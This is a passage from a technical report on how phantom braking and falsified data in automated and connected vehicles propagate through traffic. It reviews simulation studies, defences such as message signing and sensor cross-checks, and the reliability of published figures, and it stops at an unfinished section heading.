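Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same asymmetry. They simulated nine connected cars on a one-kilometre lane with a preferred speed of 10 m/s. Each car applied the IDM to each of the three cars ahead and used the lowest of the three accelerations. The researchers falsified the fifth car's inputs or commands.

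| False input or command in the fifth car | Result |
|---|---|
| Cars ahead appear 80 m further away | Hits the fourth car after 53 s |
| No cars ahead | Hits the fourth car after 43 s |
| Cars ahead appear to move at a tenth of their speed | Sixth car reaches the 600 m mark 3.9 s late |
| Commanded to brake at 2 m/s² for 10 s | Sixth car reaches the 600 m mark 11.4 s late |

The false speeds cause only a modest delay because the fifth car drops back by about 41 metres and then drives on. At 10 m/s, an IDM driver who believes the car ahead is doing 1 m/s wants 41 metres more gap than usual. Covering that distance at 10 m/s takes 4.1 seconds, close to the simulated delay.

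Using the lowest acceleration makes the cars quick to brake. One reading that makes any of the three cars seem too close or too slow is enough to slow the follower, while a reading that puts the second or third car too far away changes little. The rule does not protect against overestimating the distance to the nearest car, because the follower would then try to close up on the car beyond it.

Silwal and colleagues conclude that errors causing a car to speed up are more dangerous than those causing it to slow down. This result comes partly from the model, because IDM drivers have no reaction time and no limit on braking, so they rarely hit a slowing car. The study also assumes that the false data replaces the car's own sensor readings as well as its messages. A working radar would have had 53 seconds to detect the fourth car getting closer.

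*Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* compared electric and combustion cars. Ten vehicles, some human-driven and some with ACC, drove round a 300-metre ring for two minutes, with a fault between seconds 60 and 90. The fault affected one, two or three ACC cars across the four scenarios, and two affected cars were next to each other only in the last scenario.

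Misdirected data caused no collisions and disrupted traffic little. In the scenario with neighbouring faulty cars, speeds varied less during the fault than in the fault-free run (0.21 against 0.34 m/s for electric cars, and 0.52 against 1.19 m/s for combustion cars). After the fault, however, average speeds were 5% and 9% lower, respectively, than in the fault-free runs.

Data that was six to nine seconds old caused collisions only in the scenario with two adjacent faulty cars. But speeds on the ring were fairly steady, so old data was still nearly right. If the car ahead had braked suddenly during the fault, a single car with data that old could easily have hit it.

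The most dangerous fault made a car ignore the vehicles directly ahead and follow a more distant one. It caused collisions in all four scenarios. With one faulty car, the crash came 3 seconds after the fault began if the car was electric and 29 seconds after if it had a combustion engine. The 3-second figure looks wrong, because the electric car could accelerate at no more than 2.01 m/s², which gains about 9 metres in that time, and gaps on the ring averaged about 25 metres.

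Overall, the electric cars kept steadier speeds and recovered faster. This may not be due to their motors, because the two sets of IDM parameters come from different studies, and the electric set has a shorter time gap and more than three times the maximum acceleration. None of the simulated cars used the acceleration of the car ahead, so the results apply to ACC cars with faulty inputs and can't show how CACC would behave.

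Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) linked a detailed driving simulator to a traffic simulator and put nine human-driven vehicles behind one connected car. Their study, *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, was done for a research centre based at Clemson University. The car received genuine emergency messages that had been recorded earlier, although nothing was now in its way. It braked abruptly, its speed swung up and down, and the slowdown spread through the vehicles behind it.

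The report shows in simulation that a false message can cause needless braking and then a queue of human-driven vehicles, which is the sequence this estimate is concerned with. But it presents the effect only in graphs of speed and acceleration, without numbers, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. It lists minimum speed, queue delay and the distance the disturbance travelled as useful measures but gives no values for them, and it leaves systematic testing over repeated runs to future work.

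### A false object that several cars share

With cooperative perception, a vehicle that detects a phantom may send it to several others as a real object. Each receiver adds the phantom to its own object list, and any whose path crosses it may brake, including vehicles ahead of the first one or on another road.

A 300-metre stretch of lane holds about seven cars. A slowdown that passes from car to car at about 1.5 seconds each would take roughly ten seconds to reach the last one, while a message about a detected object would arrive in a fraction of a second. If all seven cars braked equally and at the same time, the gaps between them wouldn't change, and the eighth driver would face a slowdown that hadn't passed from car to car.

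If a fifth of the cars in mixed traffic use shared data, on average 1.4 of the seven receive the phantom, and each one that brakes surprises the driver behind it. The total delay is less than the sum of the separate delays, because a car that has already dropped back has extra room to absorb a slowdown from ahead. The main change is that several drivers, rather than one, may be following a braking car too closely. If only one car in twenty uses shared data, there is a 70% chance that none of the seven does.

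Messages can spread a perception error to vehicles on other roads at a junction, which braking passed from car to car can't do. If one vehicle reports a nonexistent object in the middle of a crossroads, vehicles on several approaches could stop.

The main experimental work is *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which simulated three to five cars sharing lidar data, one of which sent false data. Each type of test used 300 scenarios in which the false data was meant to add or remove an object within 30 metres of the receiving car. This worked in at least 86% of cases for the two more detailed kinds of sharing. When the cars shared object lists, adding a fake car almost always worked, but removing a real one nearly always failed because other vehicles still reported it.

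They also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, and ran it through Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one recording, a car was turning right on green when a fake vehicle appeared to cross its path. The fake vehicle was present in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the false data hid a real vehicle from a car pulling out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision. These recordings show that real driving software can accept a false shared object, but the cars weren't driving themselves at the time, and no vehicles followed them to show the effect on traffic.

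*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* studied subtler errors, in which a real nearby car appears slightly out of place. If the apparent position drifts steadily, tracking software can mistake the drift for sideways movement and predict that the car is about to cut in. The predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiving car, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated recordings and 7% to 11% in recordings from real vehicles. The real-vehicle range is the better starting point for an estimate, but it comes from 45 scenarios, all of which already had a car approaching closely.

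### One car's data at a traffic signal

A false message can also mislead traffic infrastructure. Chen, Yin and colleagues studied a signal controller, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that uses connected vehicles' positions and speeds to plan the traffic lights. In trials at real junctions in Arizona and California, the controller had cut total delay by 26.6%.

In simulation, false position and speed data from one vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%. That makes the delay up to 23.4% longer than at a junction that never had the system ($0.734 \times 1.681 = 1.234$). One vehicle shouldn't have this much effect on a controller that balances the needs of more than 100. The researchers traced the problem to limited computing power at the roadside, which forced the controller to plan only a few stages ahead and gave a late-arriving vehicle too much influence. More computing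 power would help, but one false report could still distort the controller's picture of traffic. While many vehicles have no radio, the controller must estimate their positions from the connected ones.

The effect can be much worse than a longer red light. In a simulation of a real junction based on an hour of filmed traffic, queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

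*A Multi-Resolution Simulation Platform for Transportation System Security Testing and Evaluation* (Feng, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way for traffic to lose time. If a vehicle seems to be arriving later than it really is, the controller may hold the green for it unnecessarily. If 20 vehicles are waiting on the other approaches and the green lasts ten seconds too long, they lose a total of 200 vehicle-seconds, as much as 167 followers lose in the running example. An unintentional error in a car's position could cause the same delay, but one overlong green is much less severe than the jam in Chen, Yin and colleagues' study, which required a vehicle to send the most damaging data repeatedly.

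### What the defences catch, and what they cost

Three common defences are signing messages digitally, checking them against the car's own sensors, and falling back from CACC to ACC. None works against every kind of error.

| Error | Signature | Check against own sensors | Fall back to ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful report of needless braking | No use, as the sender is genuine | No use, as the braking is real | Harmful, as the response comes later |
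| False data about the car ahead | Stops outsiders only | Usually works | Works, but needs a longer gap |
| False shared object | Stops outsiders only | Works only where the car can see | No effect unless the car also ignores shared objects |
| False data sent to a signal | Stops outsiders only | Needs roadside sensors | Does not apply |

In the planned US system, each vehicle signs its messages with a certificate, and receivers check the signature before acting. This check blocks altered messages and messages from senders without a valid certificate. It can't detect a genuine sender's mistake, because a message about a false object is signed just as correctly as one about a real object. Chen, Yin and colleagues assumed that every signature worked and still found the delays described above. An old message played back later also has a valid signature, so receivers have to check its time and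 place as well. The system requires certificates for every vehicle and roadside unit.

A car can use its own radar to check a message about the vehicle directly ahead. If the message reports braking at 3 m/s² and the car ahead isn't slowing, the two sources will differ by 1 m/s in speed after a third of a second. If a CACC car with a 0.6-second gap ignores the message from then on, it will have slowed by only about 0.2 m/s. A strict limit on the difference between the two sources will also reject true messages when the radar is noisy, so the threshold must be set carefully.

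If a car has only two sources and they disagree, it cannot tell which is wrong. Yang and Lv prove that a car can recover the true distance only if fewer than half of its sources are false. Their method finds the group of readings that agree most closely. Suppose three sensors give 29.8, 30.2 and 50 metres, and at most one is wrong. The first two are each 0.2 metres from their average, while the readings in any pair that includes the third are about 10 metres from theirs, so the car uses 30 metres. The error is at most three times the ordinary sensor noise. The method needs at least three independent sensors for the same measurement, and it fails if two of them share a fault.

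Cooperative perception is harder to check, because its main purpose is to show a car what it cannot see. A car that accepts only objects confirmed by its own sensors is safe from false reports but gains almost nothing from other cars. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) has each car compare the shared result with its own perception and drop senders that disagree too much. With this check, a sender that correctly reports a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry may look much like a faulty one. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) estimates how likely each vehicle is to be honest, without assuming that any of them is.

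Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead check each car's data against what other cars see. Each car maps the road around it as free, occupied or unknown and sends the map, about 10 kilobytes, to the others. The system raises an alarm if one car reports an object where another car's map shows free road. It caught 91.5% of the false data with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and took 92 milliseconds, just within one lidar cycle. In the right-turn recording, the fake vehicle was in the turning car's blind spot, but the system detected it because a third car could see the area.

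The check also catches unintentional perception errors, so it is more useful here than a defence aimed only at attackers. It fails where no uncompromised car can see the spot, and a majority vote on which cars are at fault fails if most of them are wrong. If the 3% false alarm rate applied to each of ten frames a second, a false alarm would occur about every three seconds, so a practical system would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay its response.

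The check is much weaker against small position errors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* found that it caught only 5% to 13% of them. A newer check compares the vehicles' data separately for each object that could affect the car's driving. It caught 58% to 84% of these errors in simulated data and about half in real recordings, with 5% false alarms. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, argues that such checks should be a core requirement for these systems.

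Roadside sensors can do the same for traffic signals, but every junction would need them. Chen, Yin and colleagues recommend these sensors, and Shen, Wan and colleagues developed a detection method that uses them (*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*).

**Falling back to ACC.** A CACC car that loses its messages or stops trusting them can keep driving on its own sensors. Messages can also be delayed or lost when none of the data is false. In a physical radio test by Ukkusuri and colleagues, delays rose once a receiver was getting more than 500 messages a second, and it started losing messages at 1,000.

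The car then needs a longer gap. At 25 m/s, with 5-metre cars and a 2-metre jam distance, a lane could in theory carry about 4,100 vehicles an hour with CACC gaps of 0.6 seconds, and about 2,000 with ACC gaps of 1.5 seconds.

Until the gap has opened, the car is less safe than either system is designed to be. If the ACC responds after 1.5 seconds while the gap is still 0.6 seconds, each car uses up 0.9 seconds of the 1.56-second critical time from the earlier stopping example, so a sudden stop ahead would cause a crash at the second follower instead of the sixth.

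Opening the gap itself causes a slowdown. Going from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds means dropping back 22.5 metres, which takes 11 seconds at 2 m/s below the speed of the car ahead. If ten followers do this at once, the second must drive 4 m/s slower than the leader, the third 6 m/s slower, and the tenth 20 m/s slower, almost a standstill. The tenth car can avoid this by never driving more than 2 m/s slower than the leader, but the whole line then needs nearly two minutes to spread out.

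Either way, the tenth car loses 9 seconds, more than seven times the delay from the phantom braking in the running example. A platoon that falls back at every doubtful message could therefore delay traffic more than the errors it guards against.

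## Simulating mixed traffic and reading the results

The calculations so far have each covered one line of cars, one merge, one queue or one message. A traffic simulation combines these, usually with a lane-changing rule for each car as well as a car-following model. To find the effect of a perception error, an analyst simulates the same traffic with and without the error and compares the results.

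### Choices that shape the answer

The first choice in a simulation is the road. On an open road, cars enter at one end and leave at the other, so each driver meets a traffic wave once. On a ring, the same cars keep circling and meet it repeatedly. The number of lanes determines whether drivers can leave a slow one. The road also needs to be long enough to contain the queue. In the earlier example of a car blocking one of two lanes for ten minutes, the queue reached 3.7 kilometres upstream, so a one-kilometre model would leave out most of it.

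The analyst has to choose the traffic density, which determines the gaps between cars and therefore how much room there is to absorb a slowdown. The analyst also has to choose the penetration rate of automated vehicles and the number of them that are misled, and should vary these two separately. If half the automated cars are always misled, raising the penetration rate also raises the number of misled cars, and the analyst can't tell from the results which one mattered.

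Simulated drivers vary at random, so a single run is weak evidence. Suppose mean speed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3%. If we compare ten runs with the perception error to ten without, the difference in average speed has a margin of error of about ±2.6%. Narrowing that margin to ±1% would take about 70 runs of each kind. Using the same cars and entry times in both versions reduces the number of runs needed.

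Finally, the analyst has to decide what to measure.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | How much longer an average trip takes | One event among thousands of cars |
| Speed variation | Whether traffic waves form | Delay on a road that is slow but steady |
| Throughput | How many cars get past per hour | Delay to cars that still get through |
| Share of short times-to-collision | Close calls | Lines of cars that could not stop in an emergency |
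| Total delay | The cost in vehicle-hours | Who bears it, and whether anyone crashed |

A single phantom braking event barely shows up in traffic averages. On a three-kilometre motorway carrying 10,000 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h, vehicles spend a total of 500 vehicle-hours in 100 minutes. If 100 followers each lose the 1.2 seconds of the running example, the total delay is 0.03 vehicle-hours, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Researchers therefore tend to mislead many cars at once or put a few cars on a short circular road. Both methods produce a visible effect, but their results don't apply directly to one car on an open road.

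### Random braking on a freeway

The most realistic of these simulations, by Gunter and colleagues, used the map of a nearly three-kilometre stretch of a real US interstate, with four to five lanes in one direction and several ramps. ACC cars, with parameters fitted to commercial cars, made up 20% of the traffic, and IDM drivers made up the rest. Between 5% and 20% of the ACC cars, or 1% to 4% of all traffic, braked at random for no reason. Each run lasted 100 minutes after an initial 800 seconds to fill the road.

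The researchers altered the cars' braking commands rather than their perception. This makes no difference to the cars behind, but tracking, fusion and planning filter out many real perception errors before they affect braking. The misled cars also braked harder than the false command whenever their normal ACC called for it, so the error never made them hit the car ahead.

| Strength | Deceleration | Duration | Most speed lost |
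|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 m/s² | 5 s | 1.25 m/s (3 mph) |
| Medium | 0.5 m/s² | 7.5 s | 3.75 m/s (8 mph) |
| Strong | 1.0 m/s² | 10 s | 10 m/s (22 mph) |

Even the strong setting brakes less than a third as hard as the running example, though it can take off more speed.

In light and medium traffic, weak and medium braking had very little effect. Strong braking lowered the mean speed and made speeds vary more, and the effect grew with the share of misled cars. The largest fall in mean speed, just over 7%, came in medium traffic. Throughput hardly changed. In heavy traffic, all three braking strengths seemed to reduce throughput, by up to 3% or almost 300 vehicles an hour, but the effect on speed was unclear. Gunter and colleagues suggest that dense traffic may already contain so many waves that extra braking adds little, or that lower throughput may thin out the traffic on the stretch.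 They say more runs are needed for a definite answer on heavy traffic.

Their paper also has a simple demonstration in which one vehicle in a single lane slowed by 10 m/s over 10 seconds. In dense traffic, the slowdown became a wave that grew as it moved backwards, while in lighter traffic it soon died out.

Spare room between vehicles explains much of the difference. A car that loses 10 m/s over 10 seconds and regains it at 1 m/s² ends up 100 metres behind where it would have been. Suppose the drivers behind want a 55-metre gap at 25 m/s. With 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the average gap is 95 metres, so each driver has 40 metres to spare. The first two followers can absorb 80 metres of the delay, and the third can absorb the remaining 20. With 17 vehicles per kilometre, the average gap is about 54 metres, so drivers have no room to spare.

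In a more extreme run in medium traffic, the command was 1.5 m/s² for 35 seconds. The misled car stopped for a while, and cars jammed behind it as some drivers moved to the next lane. This run resembles the blocked-lane calculation more than the phantom braking one.

### Rings with a few misled cars

Wang and colleagues put 40 cars on a 1,400-metre single-lane ring. Eight had ACC, and four of those, a tenth of all the cars, were misled. In one set of tests, the false command added an acceleration of $\delta v$, which grows with the car's speed $v$. In the linear ACC model, this has a simple meaning:

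$$k_1(s - \eta - \tau v) + \delta v = k_1\left[s - \eta - \left(\tau - \frac{\delta}{k_1}\right)v\right]$$

The false command is equivalent to a shorter time gap. With $k_1 = 0.05$, each 0.01 of $\delta$ shortens the 2.5-second gap by 0.2 seconds. The table combines this calculation with the shares of short times-to-collision that Wang and colleagues report.

| $\delta$ | Time gap in effect | Below 1.5 s | Below 2 s | Below 3 s | Below 4 s |
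|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 2.5 to 1.7 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1.3 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.08 | 0.9 s | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 s | 0.05% | 0.60% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.12 | 0.1 s | 0.09% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 4.00% |

These percentages look small partly because they cover all 40 cars. If the four misled cars accounted for all the short times, the 4% in the last row would mean they spent 40% of their time less than four seconds from a collision. Cars collided in the last two rows, where $\delta$ was at least 0.10.

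None of these rows describes phantom braking, because a positive $\delta$ makes the car speed up. Wang and colleagues also used negative values down to −0.10, which lengthens the time gap to 4.5 seconds. This raises the left side of the stability condition from 0.81 to 1.91, just short of the 2 needed for stability. As this suggests, a constant false braking command weakened the waves in the simulation, but it also reduced the number of cars the ring could carry. These tests don't cover a sudden false braking command like the one in the running example, which starts a disturbance.

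The ring adds to the effect by bringing drivers back to the same wave. The 40 cars would settle at about 14 m/s according to the steady-state equations. If a wave moves backwards at 16.6 km/h, the speed at which the queue dissolved in the blocked-lane example, each driver meets it again about every 76 seconds. The ACC cars were already string unstable, so some of the waves would have formed anyway.

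Wang and colleagues also simulated lasting sensor errors on the ring. Overestimating the gap produced more waves but also raised the ring's capacity, so this dangerous error would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only throughput.

In a 2023 University of Minnesota report, *Assessing the energy impacts of cyberattacks on low-level automated vehicles*, Stern, Li and colleagues studied much smaller errors. They simulated 20 cars on a ring either 1.4 kilometres or 400 metres long. In their standard set-up, ten cars had ACC, and five of those received small random errors, either in their acceleration or in their readings of the car ahead. Each simulation lasted 30 minutes, and they ran each case ten times.

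The misled cars strayed from their normal positions, and strayed more when the errors affected acceleration directly. The other cars mostly drove as usual, and their fuel consumption did not change significantly, even though a quarter of the traffic was misled. According to the report's abstract, such attacks "may substantially degrade traffic flow". The results give much better support to the milder statement in its conclusion, that traffic may be robust to simple attacks in terms of fuel use.

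The stability calculation suggests why the other vehicles were barely affected. Errors that change from moment to moment produce mostly fast oscillations, which car-following damps. This result is reassuring about sensor noise, but it doesn't apply to a phantom object that persists for two seconds. The researchers also introduced errors in half of the ACC cars at every penetration rate, so their finding that fuel consumption rises with that rate reflects both more ACC cars and more cars with errors.

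### One stopped car, and a whole city

*A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment* (Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues, 2024) simulated a single failed car, which is rare in this literature. The car stopped permanently on a three-lane motorway and, in separate tests, at a junction with traffic lights. The researchers ran 30 one-hour simulations at each traffic level. All the cars, including the one that failed, had human drivers.

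| Vehicles per hour per lane | Motorway mean speed, without and with the stopped car | Longest motorway queue | Time until the junction locked up (car turning left / turning right / going straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 112 and 103 km/h | 27 m | 467 / 92 / 67 s |
| 700 | 111 and 97 km/h | 67 m | 317 / 65 / 51 s |
| 900 | 109 and 89 km/h | 155 m | 228 / 58 / 47 s |
| 1,000 | 108 and 85 km/h | 274 m | 188 / 58 / 74 s |

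The motorway coped because the researchers stopped just short of the traffic levels at which it would fail. The earlier estimate put the capacity of a three-lane road with one lane blocked at 2,940 vehicles an hour, and the busiest test had 3,000 arriving. By the queue formula, the queue would grow by only 60 vehicles in an hour, which fits the short queues in the simulation. At 1,500 vehicles an hour per lane, it would grow by 1,560 an hour and soon extend past the end of the modelled road. The researchers also counted a car as queuing only if it was slower than 0.1 m/s, so they would not have counted a long queue moving at 7 km/h.

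At the junction, a car that stopped while going straight on caused gridlock in about a minute at every traffic level. Gridlock took 74 seconds at the highest flow, which breaks the trend, although queues grew fastest there. This may be due to chance, even over 30 runs, so it doesn't show that heavier traffic helps.

The stopped car lowered motorway speeds by 8% at the lowest traffic flow and 21% at the highest. The drop was statistically significant at every traffic level, but its size is more useful to know, because with thousands of simulated cars even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

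In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues measure the size of an impact by dividing speed and flow during an incident by their normal values. They rate the impact as negligible if the ratio is at least 0.75, moderate down to 0.5, major down to 0.25 and severe below that. Users can adjust these limits, which are offered as a template. On this scale, even the 21% fall, a ratio of 0.79, is negligible.

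The rating also depends on the period the analyst chooses, so a published ratio means little unless the stretch of road and the period are given with it. In the two-lane example, 3,000 vehicles an hour arrive but only 1,400 an hour get past during the ten-minute blockage. That is a flow ratio of 0.47, which counts as major. Over a full hour, all 3,000 get through because the queue clears after 26 minutes, so the ratio is 1 and the same incident counts as negligible.

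City simulations have a similar problem with averages. *Assessing the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Traffic Flow* (2026), from the University of Huddersfield, covers false messages, sabotaged vehicles and attacks on roadside units in a model of Berlin. It averages results from several simulations and concludes that some attacks could block roads completely at peak times.

Mean flow is a poor summary of simulations in which traffic can become blocked, because traffic tends either to keep moving or to stop altogether, as in Vivek and colleagues' simulations. If two runs in ten end in a complete blockage and the other eight lose nothing, mean flow falls by 20%, although no run loses 20%. The share of runs that end in blockage would be more useful for an estimate, but the phrase "could block" doesn't give that share.

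### Whether automated vehicles lengthen the chain

The simulations disagree about ordinary automated traffic because they use different models. Zheng and colleagues list studies on both sides. In one, which used the IDM for both human drivers and ACC cars, a 25% share of ACC cars eliminated congestion completely. Another, which used a linear ACC model, found only small gains in capacity, and a loss once the share of ACC cars passed 60%. If the ACC model smooths traffic, the simulation will show smoother traffic, so such results are only as reliable as the model's fit to real cars.

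Tests with real cars avoid this. In October 2021, Zheng and colleagues drove lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 cars along a 1.5-kilometre test track in China, with the leader holding a steady 20 or 30 km/h. Each line included six automated cars, spread evenly, with a 1.5-second time gap. The researchers repeated the three longer lines with humans driving all the cars. They did not repeat the seven-car line, in which every follower was automated. Disturbances grew only slightly in that line, but we can't tell from this experiment whether human drivers would have done worse.

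| Cars in line | Automated share of followers | Variation in the line's average speed at 20 km/h, human and mixed | The same at 30 km/h | Length of the line at 30 km/h, human and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 1.62 and 0.42 km/h | 1.80 and 0.56 km/h | 129 and 164 m |
| 13 | 50% | 1.09 and 1.04 km/h | 1.49 and 1.12 km/h | 162 and 209 m |
| 20 | 32% | 1.12 and 1.10 km/h | 2.31 and 1.12 km/h | 276 and 330 m |

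In the ten-car line, the automated cars clearly reduced the growth of disturbances. In the two longer lines, Zheng and colleagues found that the automated cars had no significant effect on how much disturbances grew from car to car. At 30 km/h, the average speed of the 20-car line varied half as much with automated cars, but there were only two human-driven runs to compare with.

The mixed lines were steadier but 20% to 30% longer at 30 km/h, so fewer cars passed per hour. Simulations that Zheng and colleagues fitted to the experiment suggest that steadier driving need not lengthen the line. A stronger response to relative speed made the 20-car line both steadier and slightly shorter, while a longer time gap made it steadier but longer.

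The automated cars in this experiment fail the string stability test. Their gains, both 0.3, and their 1.5-second time gap give 1.58, below the 2 needed. But even the fastest-growing oscillation grows by only about 2% per car, before allowing for delays in the engine and brakes, so a line of these cars can still be steadier than a line of human drivers.

Human drivers create traffic waves on their own. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues published a test in which a jam formed among 22 drivers on a circular track. Zheng and colleagues describe a later ring test in which waves also appeared while humans drove all the cars, before the researchers switched on a controller to damp them. If the human drivers in a simulation never produce waves, its baseline is too smooth, and any disturbance from a misled car will stand out more than it should.

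In general, an automated car shortens the chain if it amplifies the relevant oscillation less than the human driver it replaces. Suppose each human driver shrinks an oscillation by 3% and each ACC car enlarges it by 20%. The line then amplifies the oscillation once more than about 14% of the cars have ACC. If each human driver instead enlarges the oscillation by 3%, the line amplifies it even without ACC cars, and an automated car that enlarges it by 2% is a small improvement.

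The track tests suggest that today's consumer ACC, at short following settings, makes the chain longer when several such cars follow one another. That is still uncommon in mixed traffic. If 20% of cars have ACC and they mix at random, the chance that the next seven followers all have it is about 1 in 78,000. At 60%, it is 1 in 36. The Chinese experiment suggests that well-designed controllers shorten the chain in slow traffic, but only when two thirds of the cars have them. All its lines followed a leader at a steady 30 km/h or less, so it doesn't show how they would respond to phantom braking at 90 km/h.

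### Auditing a published figure

Gunter and colleagues' best-known result is that compromised ACC cars can lower the mean speed by over 7% in moderate congestion. What this implies for one misled vehicle depends on the number of compromised cars, the level of congestion and the use of mean speed as the measure.

The "over 7%" figure is the largest fall among 36 combinations of three strengths, three traffic levels and four shares of misled cars. The largest of 36 random results typically lies about two standard deviations above the average, so some of the 7% may be luck, but not all of it, because the effect rose steadily with the share of misled cars.

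**"Moderate congestion."** The paper also gives the cost of the lost time in this traffic, $307 per kilometre per hour, with an hour of a driver's time valued at $14. That makes 22 vehicle-hours of delay per kilometre each hour. If $Q$ is the flow, $v$ the normal speed and the speed falls by 7%, then

$$22 = \frac{Q}{v}\left(\frac{1}{0.93} - 1\right)$$

The density, $Q/v$, is about 290 vehicles per kilometre, or 58 to 73 per kilometre of lane. Anything above 28 per kilometre of lane is in the worst category on the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s scale, which Jayaratne and colleagues use for their motorway. Throughput in heavy traffic must be about 10,000 vehicles an hour, since 3% of it is almost 300. The flow in medium traffic was lower, so the mean speed there was below about 34 km/h. Either the road was jammed before any car behaved abnormally, or one of the published numbers needs correcting.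 The 7% should not be applied to a motorway where traffic moves at 90 km/h.

In "Compromised ACC cars," at 4% of 290 vehicles per kilometre, about 35 misled cars were on the road at any time, and the 7% is their combined effect.

Every false command in the simulation took effect. No simulated driver pressed the accelerator to cancel one, though Tesla drivers usually did. Gunter and colleagues mention the missing human response as a limitation.

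The normal ACC cars in the baseline were also string unstable, like the real cars the model is based on. This is more realistic than a smooth baseline, but it also means part of the growth comes from ACC in general. The paper describes one baseline for each traffic level and doesn't mention repeating a run with the same settings. The highest cost, $434 in heavy traffic, depends on a change in speed that the researchers call unclear.

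The figure still allows a rough estimate of the delay each misled car caused. Fewer than 400 misled cars an hour caused 22 vehicle-hours of delay per kilometre, so each caused at least 3.3 minutes per kilometre, or about 10 minutes over the whole stretch. At 34 km/h, the strong braking would bring a car almost to a stop and delay it by about 10 seconds. If each misled car braked once, its 10 minutes of delay would equal 60 cars losing 10 seconds each. If it braked six times, each braking would have delayed the equivalent of ten cars. The paper gives the strength and duration of the braking but not how often it happened, so the length of the chain could be anywhere in that range.

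The same faults recur in much of this research.

| Fault | Example | Effect on an estimate for one misled vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ring | Wang and colleagues, Stern and colleagues | Exaggerates how long waves last, but leaves out queues of arriving cars |
| Single lane | Silwal and colleagues | Leaves out drivers who escape, and those they cut in front of |
| Error always succeeds | All the simulations here | Exaggerates how often braking happens |
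| Unstable baseline | Wang and colleagues | Blames the error for waves that ACC would amplify anyway |
| Several misled cars reported as one effect | Gunter and colleagues | Exaggerates the effect of one car |
| Too few runs | Gunter and colleagues in heavy traffic | Can hide a real effect or create a false one |

A short calculation can test a result from the nine-car simulation by Silwal and colleagues. In their false-braking test, the fifth car braked at 2 m/s² for 10 seconds, and the sixth car was delayed by 11.4 seconds. If the fifth car was travelling at its preferred speed of 10 m/s, it stopped after 5 seconds, stood for 5 more and then accelerated as the IDM prescribes, which would delay it by about 15 seconds. The sixth car's shorter delay is plausible because its gap would have absorbed part of the slowdown. But the result covers only one follower, and because the model has no random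 variation, repeating the run would give the same figure without making it more certain.

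## Choosing measures that limit the spread

A measure in the misled vehicle can end the disturbance before it reaches other vehicles, but it also changes how that vehicle responds to real obstacles. Measures further back in traffic work regardless of why the car ahead braked, but they take up road space or require many vehicles to adopt them.

### Checking with a second sensor

Suppose a fleet of cars drives far enough to meet 100 real obstacles that call for automatic braking. Over that distance, the cameras detect 98 of them and also report 1,000 phantom obstacles. Each car also has radar, which detects 90% of the real obstacles and wrongly confirms 5% of the phantoms. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

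| Rule | Needless brakings | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the camera reports an object | 1,000 | 2 |
| Brake only if the radar agrees | 50 | 12 |

The check prevents 950 needless brakings but causes about 10 more missed obstacles. Any stricter test has this drawback because real obstacles sometimes fail it too, as happened with the simulated emergency brake that waited for several scans.

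Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often needless braking causes a crash. If drivers catch half of the extra missed obstacles, the check causes about five crashes, so it prevents more than it causes only if more than about 0.5% of needless brakings end in a crash. NHTSA identified no collisions in about 25,900 Tesla reports, while 2.4% of the Honda complaints alleged one. The Honda figure is probably too high because complaints exaggerate the crash share. The check looks likely to cause more crashes than it prevents for mild slowdowns, but it may prevent more than it causes for emergency stops.

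The second sensor also has to fail in different circumstances from the first. If a steel plate in the road fools both the camera and the radar, the radar confirms the phantom and the check achieves nothing. (Checks on messages from other vehicles face the same problem.)

### Limiting the braking until the object is confirmed

A car can brake gently for an unconfirmed object and hard once a second sensor or a few more frames confirm it. The table shows this compromise for a car travelling at 25 m/s. The second column is for a real obstacle that takes half a second to confirm, after which the car brakes at 8 m/s². The third is for a phantom that makes the car brake at the limit until it stops, ahead of the line of cars from the collision example, whose drivers react after 1.5 seconds and follow 1.2 seconds apart.

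| Limit before confirmation | Extra distance to stop for a real obstacle | First follower to crash behind a phantom stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 9.2 m | Sixteenth |
| 2.45 m/s² (0.25 g) | 8.5 m | Twelfth |
| 4 m/s² | 6.0 m | Sixth |
| 6 m/s² | 2.9 m | Second |
| None (8 m/s²) | 0 m | First |

Limiting braking to 2 m/s² until a second sensor confirms the obstacle adds 9.2 metres to a 39-metre stop, which is enough to turn some near misses into collisions. Not braking at all during the wait would add 12.5 metres. The limit only makes sense if confirmation comes quickly, because the vehicle will only brake gently for a real obstacle that the second sensor never detects.

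### Letting the driver overrule the car

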